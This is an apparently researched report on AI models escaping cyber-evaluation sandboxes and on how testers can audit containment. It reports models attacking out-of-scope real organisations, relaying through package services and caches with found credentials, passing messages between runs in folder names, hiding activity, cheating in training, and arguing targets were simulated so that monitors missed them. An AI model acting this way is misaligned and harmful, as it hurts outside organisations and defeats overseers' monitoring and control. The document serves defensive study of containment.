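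The model learned to cheat in training, and it went much further in the simulations. In one based on the AISI incident, it attacked another organisation's systems after describing them as real, although its instructions had put them out of scope. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. The model checked that the site appeared to be real, then attacked it to get the answers.

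Before this training, the model had never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations. Anthropic says several of its public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Those models had also been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the flaws in the 80 environments are a more likely cause than reinforcement learning in general.

The trained model seemed to act mainly to raise its score, much as METR found that OpenAI's agents focused heavily on the scorer. When a test had no obvious scorer, the model behaved well, and the researchers found no sign that it acted to preserve itself or sabotage research. A developer who tested it only in ordinary conversations could therefore easily miss the problem.

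The researchers tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. All 80 environments were open to cheating, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10% of its normal training environments in an April 2026 review, for a mixture of faults. A smaller share of flawed environments may have a weaker effect. But Anthropic also admits that its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment and left it in use too long.

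The experiment is better evidence about tasks that reward cheating than about impossible tasks. If a model fails a task whatever it does, training has no success to reinforce. A task that a model can pass only by breaking the rules, like the one with the social media post, is more dangerous because training can reinforce the rule-breaking. A model trained on such tasks may then also break the rules in a test like ExploitGym.

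## What should be checked before a test begins?

Before the first run, testers could have found many of the faults described so far. After the incidents of July 2026, the organisations involved announced what they would check in future, and an Australian government agency published guidance for others who run such tests. The seven checks below draw on those documents.

The order of the checks matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. An auditor can't confirm that a route is closed without knowing that it exists, and a monitor can't detect a model leaving the scope of a test until somebody has written the scope down.

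### List every path out of the sandbox

The auditor lists every system the model can contact from the sandbox, then every system those systems can contact, and continues until the list stops growing. For each system, the auditor should record what the model could do there (read, write or run code) and which credentials it would need.

In July, OpenAI's models had no direct internet access, but they could reach a package service that did. In its plan of action, OpenAI concludes that blocking direct access is not enough when a test can reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private links that may lead outside. It now also bars high-risk workloads from indirect internet access, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services those workloads can still reach.

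A service's intended purpose is a poor guide to what a model can do with it. OpenAI gave some research workloads a central cache for reading web pages. On 26 May, agents used the cache to write to Hugging Face with credentials that users had exposed, and set up a relay there to reach other sites. An auditor who recorded the cache as read-only without trying to write through it would have missed this.

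In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, also recommends looking for such routes. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, a practice called threat modelling. It also recommends credentials that expire soon and that staff can revoke quickly. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens, valid for a year, for the rebuilt package service. Shorter-lived tokens would have been less useful to later runs, though they would not have kept the agents out.

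Some of a model's tools may run outside the sandbox. METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the user guide to the platform METR uses for its own evaluations, explains that some AI developers offer web search and code execution on their own servers. The sandbox's network rules do not govern those tools, so METR tells users to treat enabling one as granting network access.

### Verify that the network is closed

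Anthropic asks its partners to allow only one outside connection, to the API through which the harness exchanges text with the model. Partners should keep the keys to that connection outside the sandbox and verify the whole configuration before every evaluation.

The auditor has to try to connect to the internet from every machine in the exercise, using every credential the exercise contains, because Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found along the way. This check would also have caught the fault in Irregular's tests, where the isolation "had never actually been implemented", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*. Nothing had broken, so an auditor who read the plans or looked for signs of damage might have found nothing wrong.

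A failed connection is informative only if the probe works. The auditor can check this by running the same probe from a machine that should have internet access.

METR has automated part of this check. At the stricter of its platform's two isolation levels, a test will not start if a required control is missing, and a task cannot enable its own internet access. Blocking the test is safer than showing a warning, which somebody has to read and act on. But the looser level applies unless the platform's operator has changed the default, and at that level each task's own files set what the sandbox can reach. METR therefore advises users to start with one small run and check what the sandbox is allowed to contact.

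OpenAI is adding a second layer of network controls outside the sandbox, independent of the first. An auditor has to test the two layers separately, because a probe sent from inside the sandbox may never get past the first one. To test the outer layer, the auditor has to start from the host machine, as if a model had already taken it over. Two of OpenAI's agents took over a host machine on 9 July. OpenAI says it designed its new architecture assuming that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised.

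Software can also search for configuration errors. AISI published a case study on 7 July 2026 about using frontier models to look for them in its own research platform.

### Confirm that runs cannot reach one another

An auditor can leave a harmless marker in one run and look for it from another, both while the first run is active and after it has ended. The hard part is thinking of every place a model could leave something. In May, OpenAI's agents wrote messages in files on the package service, and in July they put them in folder names. An auditor who tried only to save a file could have missed the second method. OpenAI's timeline also records agents exchanging messages in June on a second copy of the package service, so the auditor has to check every copy.

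This check gets less attention in the published advice than the internet connection. METR's platform prevents sandboxes from reaching other evaluations by default. OpenAI plans to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to escalate an incident. That would help responders during a test, but it would not show beforehand whether runs can coordinate.

Anthropic's practices include no separate check for whether agents can share material. A partner that fully followed Anthropic's network rule would have no package service for agents to share, but agents could still leave material on a machine that the partner reused for the next run.

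If a test has open internet access, its runs can find one another on any public website, as AISI's did on GitHub. The tester should therefore assume that one run's discovery may reach the others.

### Confirm that each task can be solved as intended

Anthropic asks partners to confirm that every challenge is "solvable in principle". AISI has added checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. AISI's stricter standard matters because the task that led Mythos 5 to publish a malicious package may have been solvable in principle, but only by doing something no tester should have wanted.

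The most direct check is to have a person or script complete the task in the finished environment, with the same prompt and tools the model will get. This would have exposed the broken target in the o1-preview case if it was already failing before the test began. Running the script again during a long test would also catch a target that fails later.

Task designers don't always have a known solution to try, as in ExploitGym. Removing every task without one would avoid the frustration that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also remove the tasks most likely to show that a model can do something its testers can't. As a compromise, testers could run these tasks separately, with tighter containment and smaller budgets, and tell the model how to report that a task looks impossible.

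A small trial run helps with both kinds of task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026), written by a group of government AI institutes, recommends starting with a small part of the test, then alternating between small and larger runs until testers are confident that everything works. It also recommends reading transcripts, particularly those of failed runs. A failed run may be the first sign that a task is broken, but testers looking only for inflated scores have little reason to read its transcript.

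### Write the scope as instructions

Anthropic wants every prompt to specify the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It gives "You should not access the internet" as an example of good wording and "You do not have internet access" as an example of bad wording. The good wording still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, which would make the bad wording false.

An auditor can go through the prompt sentence by sentence and verify or remove each claim about the environment. The names of fictional companies need checking too, since Irregular and the iCTF organisers each invented a target that shared its name with a real business. The auditor should also compare the prompt with the list of paths. If the model can reach a system that isn't a target, the prompt should prohibit access to that system, preferably by forbidding anything not expressly permitted.

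AISI's prompts were misconfigured in only some of its runs, so reading one template may not be enough. The auditor needs to see the text as the model receives it, including the summaries that replace earlier text in long runs. Those summaries should still contain the scope.

A test needs a closed network even when the instructions are clear. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against relying only on prompts or built-in model safeguards, and OpenAI's agents did not follow a written rule in ExploitGym.

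### Trip the monitor on purpose

Anthropic asks partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, with software that has been given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a human and end the exercise. AISI, which had no such monitor in July, built one before it resumed its highest-risk tests.

OpenAI plans to test its monitoring regularly with automated probes. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys meant to reveal an intruder that touches them.

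Before a test, an auditor can check the monitor by replaying a scripted run that takes a harmless action outside the scope, such as trying to contact a website that the testers own. This should show whether the monitor blocks the action or only reports it afterwards, and how long the alert takes to reach a person. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders needed more than five hours after the alert to begin stopping the runs, so an auditor who checked only the alert would have learned little about how long the agents could continue.

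The script needs at least two versions. In one, the model should state plainly in its written reasoning that it is leaving the scope. In the other, it should argue that the target is simulated, because Anthropic found that this argument would have caused monitors reading the reasoning after a run to miss Mythos 5's attack. The auditor should also replay hacking that the test permits. If the monitor stops that too, staff will soon learn to dismiss its alerts.

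The auditor should also trigger an alert from each system on the list of paths. A monitor that covers only the commands sent to the sandbox may record the order to attack but miss what a program left on another machine does afterwards. OpenAI's agents acted from the package service, the host machine and other companies' servers.

### Rehearse the shutdown

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and making sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if alerted staff do not respond quickly.

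AISI's response in July gives a rough standard. Within an hour of raising the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. But AISI had far fewer runs to find and stop than OpenAI did.

A rehearsal should measure the time from the alert until the last process stops, including at night or on a weekend. It should also check what remains afterwards, because stopping a model doesn't revoke the credentials it has copied, close the accounts it has opened or remove a program it has left on another company's server.

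METR's platform has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that tears it down immediately. A graceful ending may preserve more evidence but may also give the model more time to act. Staff should decide in advance when to use each command.

The technical part of the rehearsal would not have prevented OpenAI's mistake of 27 June, when responders could have stopped the run but advised against stopping it. The organisers need to test that decision by giving the people on call an ambiguous alert and seeing what they do. OpenAI says its new procedure will specify who can pause a test, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Specifying who can approve a restart matters because OpenAI's cyber tests resumed on 7 July even though the response leaders did not understand how agents had been communicating.

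### How the published guidance compares

The organisations agree that no single barrier is enough and that containment cannot rely on the model behaving well. AISI wrote that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". All the organisations include monitoring.

Anthropic and AISI differ on how to decide the strength of the sandbox. Anthropic defaults to a hardened sandbox without internet access for every cyber evaluation. AISI's 2025 sandboxing guidance tells testers to match the restrictions on tools, host and network to the risk of each evaluation. Technical leads and the senior person responsible for the work are supposed to decide this together. AISI kept this approach in the Engineering Playbook it released for other evaluators in June 2026.

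Matching containment to risk avoids unnecessary restrictions, but it requires an up-to-date risk estimate. AISI's estimate was out of date a month later. A fixed default is safer when testers misjudge a model, which is likely if nobody has tested it before.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists each best cover the failures that the company had just experienced. OpenAI's models broke through barriers, and its plan of action concentrates on infrastructure, monitoring, training and incident response. It doesn't include checking that tasks are solvable or rewriting the test prompts. Anthropic's models used an open connection after receiving a false prompt. Its practices cover both problems but don't mention separating runs or rehearsing a shutdown. A tester who used only one list would miss checks that the other company's incident had shown to be necessary.

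The Australian guidance, published in November, has a wider audience than either. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests, but it also covers organisations trying out AI agents for their own cyber defence, which may have much less experience of containing them than a developer or AISI has. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its role, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had issued a notice about OpenAI's test.

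The international network's document has the broadest backing but covers containment the least. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the document on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, as the network's first best-practice guidance. The guidance is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it excludes tests of agents. It refers readers to other publications, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, for how to configure sandboxes. It recommends switching off internet access where a test doesn't need it, but as a precaution against cheating rather than for containment.

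None of these documents has the force of law. Anthropic's practices come closest to being binding, because it has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. Anthropic decides who receives those models, so it can refuse a partner that won't comply. It also says it follows the practices internally, but no one else holds it to them. In August, it was still preparing companion practices for partners with access to Mythos 5.

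OpenAI's plan is a set of promises about its own conduct, reviewed by its internal safety group and a board committee. AISI has less power than a regulator would. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, though it hoped best practice could later inform formal standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A developer can therefore set conditions for AISI's tests more easily than AISI can set conditions for the developer's tests.

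The international network also cites a passage from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily. The passage requires signatories to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. This would give them a reason to check their tasks and scorers, but it doesn't address whether the model can escape the test environment.

### When does an audit expire?

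An audit describes one model in one environment. Anthropic asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, which is practical for checks that software can run in minutes. Reconstructing every path out of the sandbox or having a person solve the tasks takes longer, so testers need to know which changes make those results out of date.

A new model may be able to exploit a flaw that the previous model couldn't, even if the network hasn't changed, as AISI's open connection showed. More training can have the same effect without a change of name, as with OpenAI's research model. So can a larger computing budget, since AISI found that longer runs make escape more likely.

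Changes to the environment can be harder to notice, because the team that maintains a shared service may not know which tests depend on it. The faulty game at DEF CON in 2020 had worked until somebody merged a configuration change between two sessions. Testers can guard against such changes by recording exactly what they audited. The international network recommends storing the model version, provider, evaluation code version and all relevant settings with the results of each run. If those details differ from the audit's, the audit doesn't cover the run. The record would also need to include the versions and settings of shared services, since a package service can change while the evaluation code stays the same.

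Auditors should check a repair more closely than an ordinary update. OpenAI brought its rebuilt package service online early on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later an agent found a new route through it to the public internet. After an incident, the auditor should therefore repeat the attack that worked before and also look for other ways to achieve the same result. One serious flaw also suggests that the service has had less scrutiny than people assumed and may contain other flaws.

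A new vendor brings an environment that the developer has never seen and, as with Irregular, its own assumptions about who is responsible for closing the network. The developer can learn almost nothing about that environment from an audit of a previous vendor's. The new vendor's experience with other developers is little help either, since three of them received tests with the same fault.

| What has changed | What to check again |
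|---|---|
| The model, its training or its computing budget | Whether the model could now exploit any listed path; whether the monitor recognises its behaviour |
| A shared service | Paths out, the closed network, separation between runs, and tasks that use the service |
| A repair after an incident | Everything the fault affected, other routes to the same result, and the shutdown |
| The vendor | Everything |

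An audit completed before a test can't detect changes that happen during it. OpenAI's agents worked for days and altered the systems around them, so a sandbox that was sound at the start might not have been a day later. Automated probes that run throughout the test can detect such changes.

### Realism against containment

Closing the network makes a test safer but less like a real attack. AISI had allowed open network access to measure the most a model could do, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the connection as mirroring the tools an attacker would use. AISI also called this setup common practice in evaluations of frontier models.

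The argument has some force. AISI explained in 2025 that testers can't easily predict which tools a model will need for a long task. If the model can't fetch a tool it needs, it may fail at something a criminal could do with the same model. If the developer then released the model because of that low score, the release could harm far more people than a test would affect.

Internet access doesn't always make a score more accurate, because models can use it to find published solutions or one another's work. A real attacker has no published solution for breaking into a particular company, so a test that lets a model look one up is less realistic in that respect.

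It also helps to consider separately each thing a model may need from the internet, such as software, reference material or other people to interact with. Testers can install software in advance or supply it from an internal service. They can store copies of web pages for reference and simulate the people and companies that an attacker would deceive.

These substitutes all have drawbacks. OpenAI used a package service and a web cache in place of the open internet, and agents got out through both. Simulated people respond less convincingly than real ones, and a model that notices the simulation may behave differently. But testers can improve a simulation or repair a package service, whereas the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had never agreed to take part. Realism is a poor justification for giving a model access to people who have not consented.

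After the incident, AISI changed its position and said that testers would have to justify internet access each time instead of treating it as the default. It also began adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, which it hopes will preserve the necessary realism. It completed the first phase of its changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluations.

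Anthropic also allows exceptions. When an evaluation of a pre-release model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go outside the declared scope. AISI starts with whether the test needs the connection, while Anthropic starts with whether anyone could stop a model that misused it. Both conditions seem necessary, because a useful connection can still be too dangerous, and good monitoring doesn't justify opening one that the test doesn't need.

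Anthropic has not said how reliable the detection must be. A monitor that blocked 95% of the 19 unsanctioned actions at AISI would have let about one through, possibly the attempt to plant malicious code. Stopping a run afterwards can't take back a message that somebody has already read. For tests with internet access, the monitor therefore has to block actions before they take effect, and the network should block the most harmful ones whether or not the monitor detects them.

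OpenAI limits high-risk workloads to a cached internet service, which they can use only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads can fetch live pages through the service, but only case by case. This rule gives up more realism than AISI's or Anthropic's, but given the cache's history, OpenAI still has to prove that models can't write through it.

Testers could measure how closing the network affects scores by running the same tasks with and without a tightly restricted connection, in a small number of supervised runs. They could then compare the scores after excluding any passes that relied on published answers. If the scores were close, the connection would be hard to justify. If they were far apart, testers could use the transcripts to identify which tools made the difference and put those tools inside the sandbox.

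## Can the model being measured test its own sandbox?

The most informative test of a sandbox is an attack by the model it has to contain, because a weaker tester, whether a person or an earlier model, may miss an opening that this model would find. But this test means telling a model of unknown ability to break out before anyone knows whether the sandbox can contain it.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 deliberately flawed sandboxes that models try to escape. The researchers had a working escape for each one, so a model's failure never meant the sandbox was secure. The models they tested first, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, never escaped the sandboxes in the two hardest categories. An auditor who relied on those models would have approved sandboxes with known holes. Within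 about two months, the researchers had tested Claude Mythos Preview, which escaped all 18 at least once.

Mythos Preview had a computing budget up to 40 times that of the earlier models, which explains part of the difference. But Claude Opus 4.6 had the same budget and failed 31 times, while Mythos Preview failed 14 times.

Smaller models often did about as well as large ones on the most obvious configuration mistakes, so an old model or a short script might have found the open connection in Irregular's tests. The model being measured is most useful as a tester once those mistakes are fixed and only hard-to-find flaws remain.

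### A sandbox inside a sandbox

Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the tested model check its own sandbox. The model first reads the sandbox's configuration and looks for weaknesses without acting on them. The testers then tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. They do this without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

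Reading the configuration carries little risk, and it can reveal openings that the model would not happen to use in a live escape attempt. If the testers fix those openings first, the model can spend the live attempt looking for less obvious flaws.

The second, outer sandbox doesn't fully remove the circularity, because somebody has to judge whether it is secure. But it is easier to secure, because it only has to contain the inner sandbox. The inner one needs software, targets and supporting services to make the test realistic, and each of these may offer a way out. The outer one can do without most of them.

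Marchand and colleagues used this arrangement, running each container inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still isolated from the computer running the test. Models still found four unintended routes to the flag. Two of these used default login settings in the virtual machine, which the researchers then changed. The layers should also be of different kinds, because two containers that share a kernel can fail from the same flaw.

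Working offline protects outsiders, but it also changes what the model is testing. If auditors had moved Irregular's exercises into an offline sandbox, the model could not have found the mistaken internet connection, because the move would have removed it. The auditors would still have had to check the real network separately. The same problem applies to a copied package service. OpenAI's models got out by making the service contact the internet for them, so an offline copy needs a harmless imitation of the internet to contact.

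The order to stop and report works only if the model obeys it, so supervisors need their own means of stopping the run. In Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three steps. A clear way to quit may work better. Anthropic reran its internal research model with instructions that it could use a command to end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the rerun started from the point where the model discovered that its target was down, it quit within four turns every time. It quit within ten turns only 40% of the time when the rerun started later, after it had begun debating whether the internet was real.

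Evaluators also need a way to detect an escape that the model doesn't report. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its four incidents, but in AISI's test Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A secret flag outside the inner sandbox, like the ones Google used in kCTF, proves an escape only if the model submits it. Logs kept by the outer sandbox can show an escape without the model's cooperation.

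Anthropic has used its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview, and it ran a separate escape test on that model in April 2026. This testing did not prevent the July incidents, which happened in a partner's environment. Anthropic later acknowledged that its work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

After the incidents, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations of pre-release models. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic has also assigned pre-release models to attack the software that runs its virtual machines.

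### Testing all the time

OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. The tools will look for flaws in software, supporting services and configuration, not only in individual systems. OpenAI's existing security teams are running the first assessments, and the company is working towards more autonomous, continuous attacks.

Continuous testing suits an environment that changes often, because a single audit soon goes out of date. But while OpenAI plans to have its own models do the testing, the plan doesn't specify that the model about to be evaluated will be one of them. If an older model does all the testing, it may miss flaws that the new one can find.

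A permanent team of attacking models also collects working attacks. OpenAI would have to keep the team's notes and credentials away from the models under test, because agents in July used material that earlier runs had left behind.

### What does a clean result show?

Suppose a model tries to escape 300 times and always fails. The escape rate could be zero, or too low to show up in 300 attempts.

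If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 300, that chance is about 5%. A success rate much above 1% would therefore probably have produced at least one escape, but a lower rate could easily have produced none. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. When n is large and every attempt fails, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

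| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the escape rate | Expected escapes in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even if the testers make as many practice attempts as they plan to make real runs and see no escapes, the real runs could still produce three escapes on average. A single escape can harm an outside organisation, so a clean result offers little reassurance.

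The calculation also assumes that the practice attempts resemble the real runs, especially in length. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. The research model looked for other targets only after the harness automatically shut down its assigned machine, which was set to run for 24 hours. A practice run that ended after a few hours would have shown no problem in either case.

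Long attempts are hard to supervise. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. At 10 hours each, 300 attempts would take 3,000 hours to watch. Anthropic asks partners to test at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, but it also asks for close human supervision. In practice, software would have to watch most of the attempts and alert a person when something looked wrong.

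Testers also have to decide which attempts count as clean. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures on SandboxEscapeBench, the sandbox had stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues count these as failed escapes, which is reasonable because a crash attracts attention and stops the model. But a crash also shows that the model damaged the sandbox, so an auditor should investigate it rather than count it as clean.

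### Applying this to the published incidents

In July, Anthropic reported six runs with break-ins among the 141,006 it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, testers would need about 70,000 practice runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But a single configuration check could have found the open connection, because it was available whether or not a model used it. The break-ins were rare because they also depended on what the model did, such as giving up on its assigned target.

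The 70,000 figure is a poor guide to any particular exercise, because the reviewed runs came from many environments. Four of the six break-ins happened in the same exercise. If Anthropic had run that exercise 200 times, for example, its rate would have been 2%, and about 150 practice runs would have been enough. The seventh run, which Anthropic found in August, was not part of that search, so it can't simply be added to the six.

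The problem AISI reported was much more common, with 10 of its 122 runs going out of scope, including nine of the 43 with Mythos 5. At the Mythos 5 rate of 21%, 13 pilot runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one out-of-scope run, which someone would have had to read the transcripts to notice. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be 11% to 35%, and the same chance would then take between 7 and 25 pilot runs.

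The pilot would have had to use Mythos 5. All 44 runs with the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were clean. An auditor who saw only those runs would have put the upper bound at about 7%, a third of Mythos 5's rate.

A pilot that used AISI's original internet connection would also have put real people at risk. To avoid this, the pilot could have used simulated replies, as AISI's later investigation did, or a monitor that blocked any attempt to post or send something.

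Neither AISI nor Anthropic collected these figures to estimate how often models escape. In both cases the access was already open, so the data show how often models misused it rather than how often they could break a barrier. The figures cannot be used to predict how many attempts it would take to find a flaw like the one in OpenAI's package service.

Anthropic has since built Siren, a test of what models do when they can get out of their sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they behaved badly after doing so far less often than earlier models did. At those rates, 8 to 14 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing a model reach outside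 at least once.

The scenarios are designed to tempt the model, so the rates may be lower in an ordinary test. Still, the rates fit AISI's experience. Carefully reading a few pilot runs may be enough to find an easy opening that helps with the task, though even hundreds of clean runs can't rule out a difficult one.

### Would the model try its hardest?

A model's failure to escape is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure if the model did not make a serious attempt. On SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 stopped issuing commands before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, while Claude Opus 4.5 always continued to the end. GPT-5.2 also escaped less often than the older GPT-5 (27% compared with 50%). Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills, but they can't tell from outside. Reluctance may also explain some of the drop, because GPT-5.2 produced text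 resembling a refusal in about 46% of its attempts, often asking for authorisation.

Models' willingness to escape varies just as much when nobody asks them to. Anthropic gave several models tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. That result is encouraging about Mythos 5.1's behavior, but it doesn't show whether a real sandbox would have stopped it, so a sandbox test has to explicitly order the model to escape. Siren's mitigations, which include describing the sandbox's rules to the model, would be counterproductive in such a test because they make the model less likely to reach outside.

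A partial remedy is to plant a known flaw of realistic difficulty in a copy of the sandbox and tell the model to escape. If the model misses the flaw, its failure to escape from the original is weak evidence that the original is secure. If it finds the flaw, the auditor knows that it was trying and had enough skill to find at least that kind of flaw. Effort and skill don't always go together, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was much less capable than GPT-5 but never gave up early. A model hiding its ability could still find the planted flaw and conceal another, so the auditor should also use methods that don't rely on the model's effort, such as connection probes, human attackers and other models.

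### When runs share what they learn

The 3/n rule requires independent attempts. If attempts can exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did, 300 of them may amount to far fewer separate searches. Suppose they formed ten groups, with discoveries shared within each group. If none of the groups escaped, the upper bound on each group's chance of escaping would be about 26%, so a large test could easily include a group that escapes.

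Isolating the practice attempts solves that problem, but if the real runs can communicate, a low escape rate among isolated attempts will underestimate the danger, because one discovery can spread to every run. The auditor therefore has to close the channels between the real runs before using the rate to predict the number of escapes.

Attempts can also be related without any communication, because they usually start with the same model and prompt and so may all overlook the same flaw. Anthropic raises a similar question about decisions within a single run. When it replayed its research model from the moment it recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether each later decision was closer to an independent chance to stop, in which case the model would probably stop eventually, or whether the decisions were closely linked,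 in which case it might continue indefinitely. Testers can make their attempts less alike by varying the prompts, starting points and models, but the result is then no longer a single escape rate for one setup.

### Planning for a sandbox that fails

A later model may also find an escape route that the current one missed, as Mythos Preview did on SandboxEscapeBench. Repeating the escape test with each new model helps, but it can't reveal escapes that require an ability no model has yet. Testers can add barriers so that one new discovery is not enough for a model to escape.

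Using two barriers can also reduce the number of attempts testers need. To show that a single barrier fails in no more than one run in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. If two barriers fail independently, testers could reach a similar figure with 600 attempts, 300 on each barrier. Surviving 300 attempts supports a failure rate of 1% for each barrier, which gives a combined rate of about one in 10,000.

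The two barriers are rarely that independent. OpenAI's outer network controls, for example, did not stop agents that went through the package service. An auditor has to look for shared services, credentials and software before multiplying the two rates, and even then the product is only an estimate.

A tester who assumes that the first barrier will fail also doesn't have to wait for a rare escape. The tester can start the model outside that barrier, but still inside the outer sandbox, and see what it does next. Anthropic's later simulations did something similar for the incidents in Irregular's tests. Models were given a hacking task on a simulated internet, and the only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The automated program that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the real rate is probably lower. Even at 10%, testers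 would need about 30 simulated runs, rather than 70,000 ordinary ones, to have a good chance of seeing what the model would do with an open connection.

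## Who should carry out the audit?

A model can attack its own sandbox, but people have to arrange the attack, check whatever the model can't check, and decide whether the test may begin. They need the skill to find a weakness, access to the systems that might contain it, and enough independence to report it. Somebody also needs the power to stop the test, and none of the obvious candidates meets all four requirements.

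### Developers and vendors

The team that built a test knows what each task needs, holds the credentials and can fix a fault the same day. But it is also likely to hold the same assumptions that led to the fault. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July but missed what models could do through the package service. A team that needs results before a release also has a reason to start the test on time rather than delay it for an audit.

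Anthropic has tried combining the builders' checks with a separate review, though for training environments rather than cyber tests. In April 2026, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It asked the owners of each environment to test and repair it, and rebuilt its review process so that every repaired environment needed a new certificate before returning to training. Reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

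A developer's security staff are usually better at attacking systems than the people who build the evaluations, and they may have the authority to interrupt other work. That April, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. But the effort overlooked evaluations, so they did not benefit from the team's skill or authority.

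A vendor can inspect all of its own environment, and one repair protects all its customers. Irregular paused its tests in July, added safeguards and told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models. It also ran its own investigation, according to IT Brief New Zealand. But Anthropic had found the break-ins in its transcripts several days before Irregular contacted OpenAI. A vendor that audits itself is also judging a product it wants to keep selling. Developers should therefore test a vendor's environment themselves, even if the vendor is better at cyber security than they are.

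### Outside candidates

A hired security firm has experience of breaking into networks, and its contract can guarantee access. But its client chooses it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The nearest documented case is at METR, which worked with security consultants after attackers in March stole a key for using public AI models and in May probed its public-facing systems (METR, 2026). The consultants helped investigate past attacks by humans, which is different from predicting what a model might do in a test.

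A government institute has no model to sell and can draw on intelligence agencies' knowledge, as AISI did after its July incident. AISI can stop its own tests but has no legal power to stop a developer's.

The closest precedent for paying outsiders bounties to audit a harness is Google's reward programme for breaking kCTF, its contest system, which was not built for AI tests. Bounty hunters have little reason to protect the organiser's reputation, and many people with different skills can take part. But they cannot stop a test, and a developer would be reckless to let strangers into a harness while it was running a model with reduced safeguards. The developer could give them a copy of the harness without the model, as long as the copy included the real package service and network rules.

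Non-profit evaluators, such as METR, know more than most security firms about how models behave. But these evaluators depend on the developer for access and can stop a test only with the developer's permission.

| Auditor | Skill | Access | Independence | Power to stop a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Knows the tasks, may share the mistaken assumptions | Full | Low | Yes, but wants the results |
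| Developer's security staff | Strong on networks | Full, if tests are part of their job | Moderate | Depends on their authority |
| Vendor | Strong on cyber tests | Full for its own environment | Low | Yes, for its own tests |
| Hired security firm | Strong on networks, varies on models | Set by contract | Moderate | Only if the contract grants it |
| Non-profit evaluator | Strong on model behaviour | Set by agreement | Higher, but dependent on access | Only if the developer grants it |
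| Government institute | Strong on both | Set by agreement | High towards developers | Only for its own tests |
| Bounty hunters | Very varied | A copy of the system | High | None |

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The fullest published example of outside access is METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators arrived after the models had escaped and OpenAI had stopped the runs, so this was not a pre-run audit. But the terms of their access show what an outsider could get from a willing developer.

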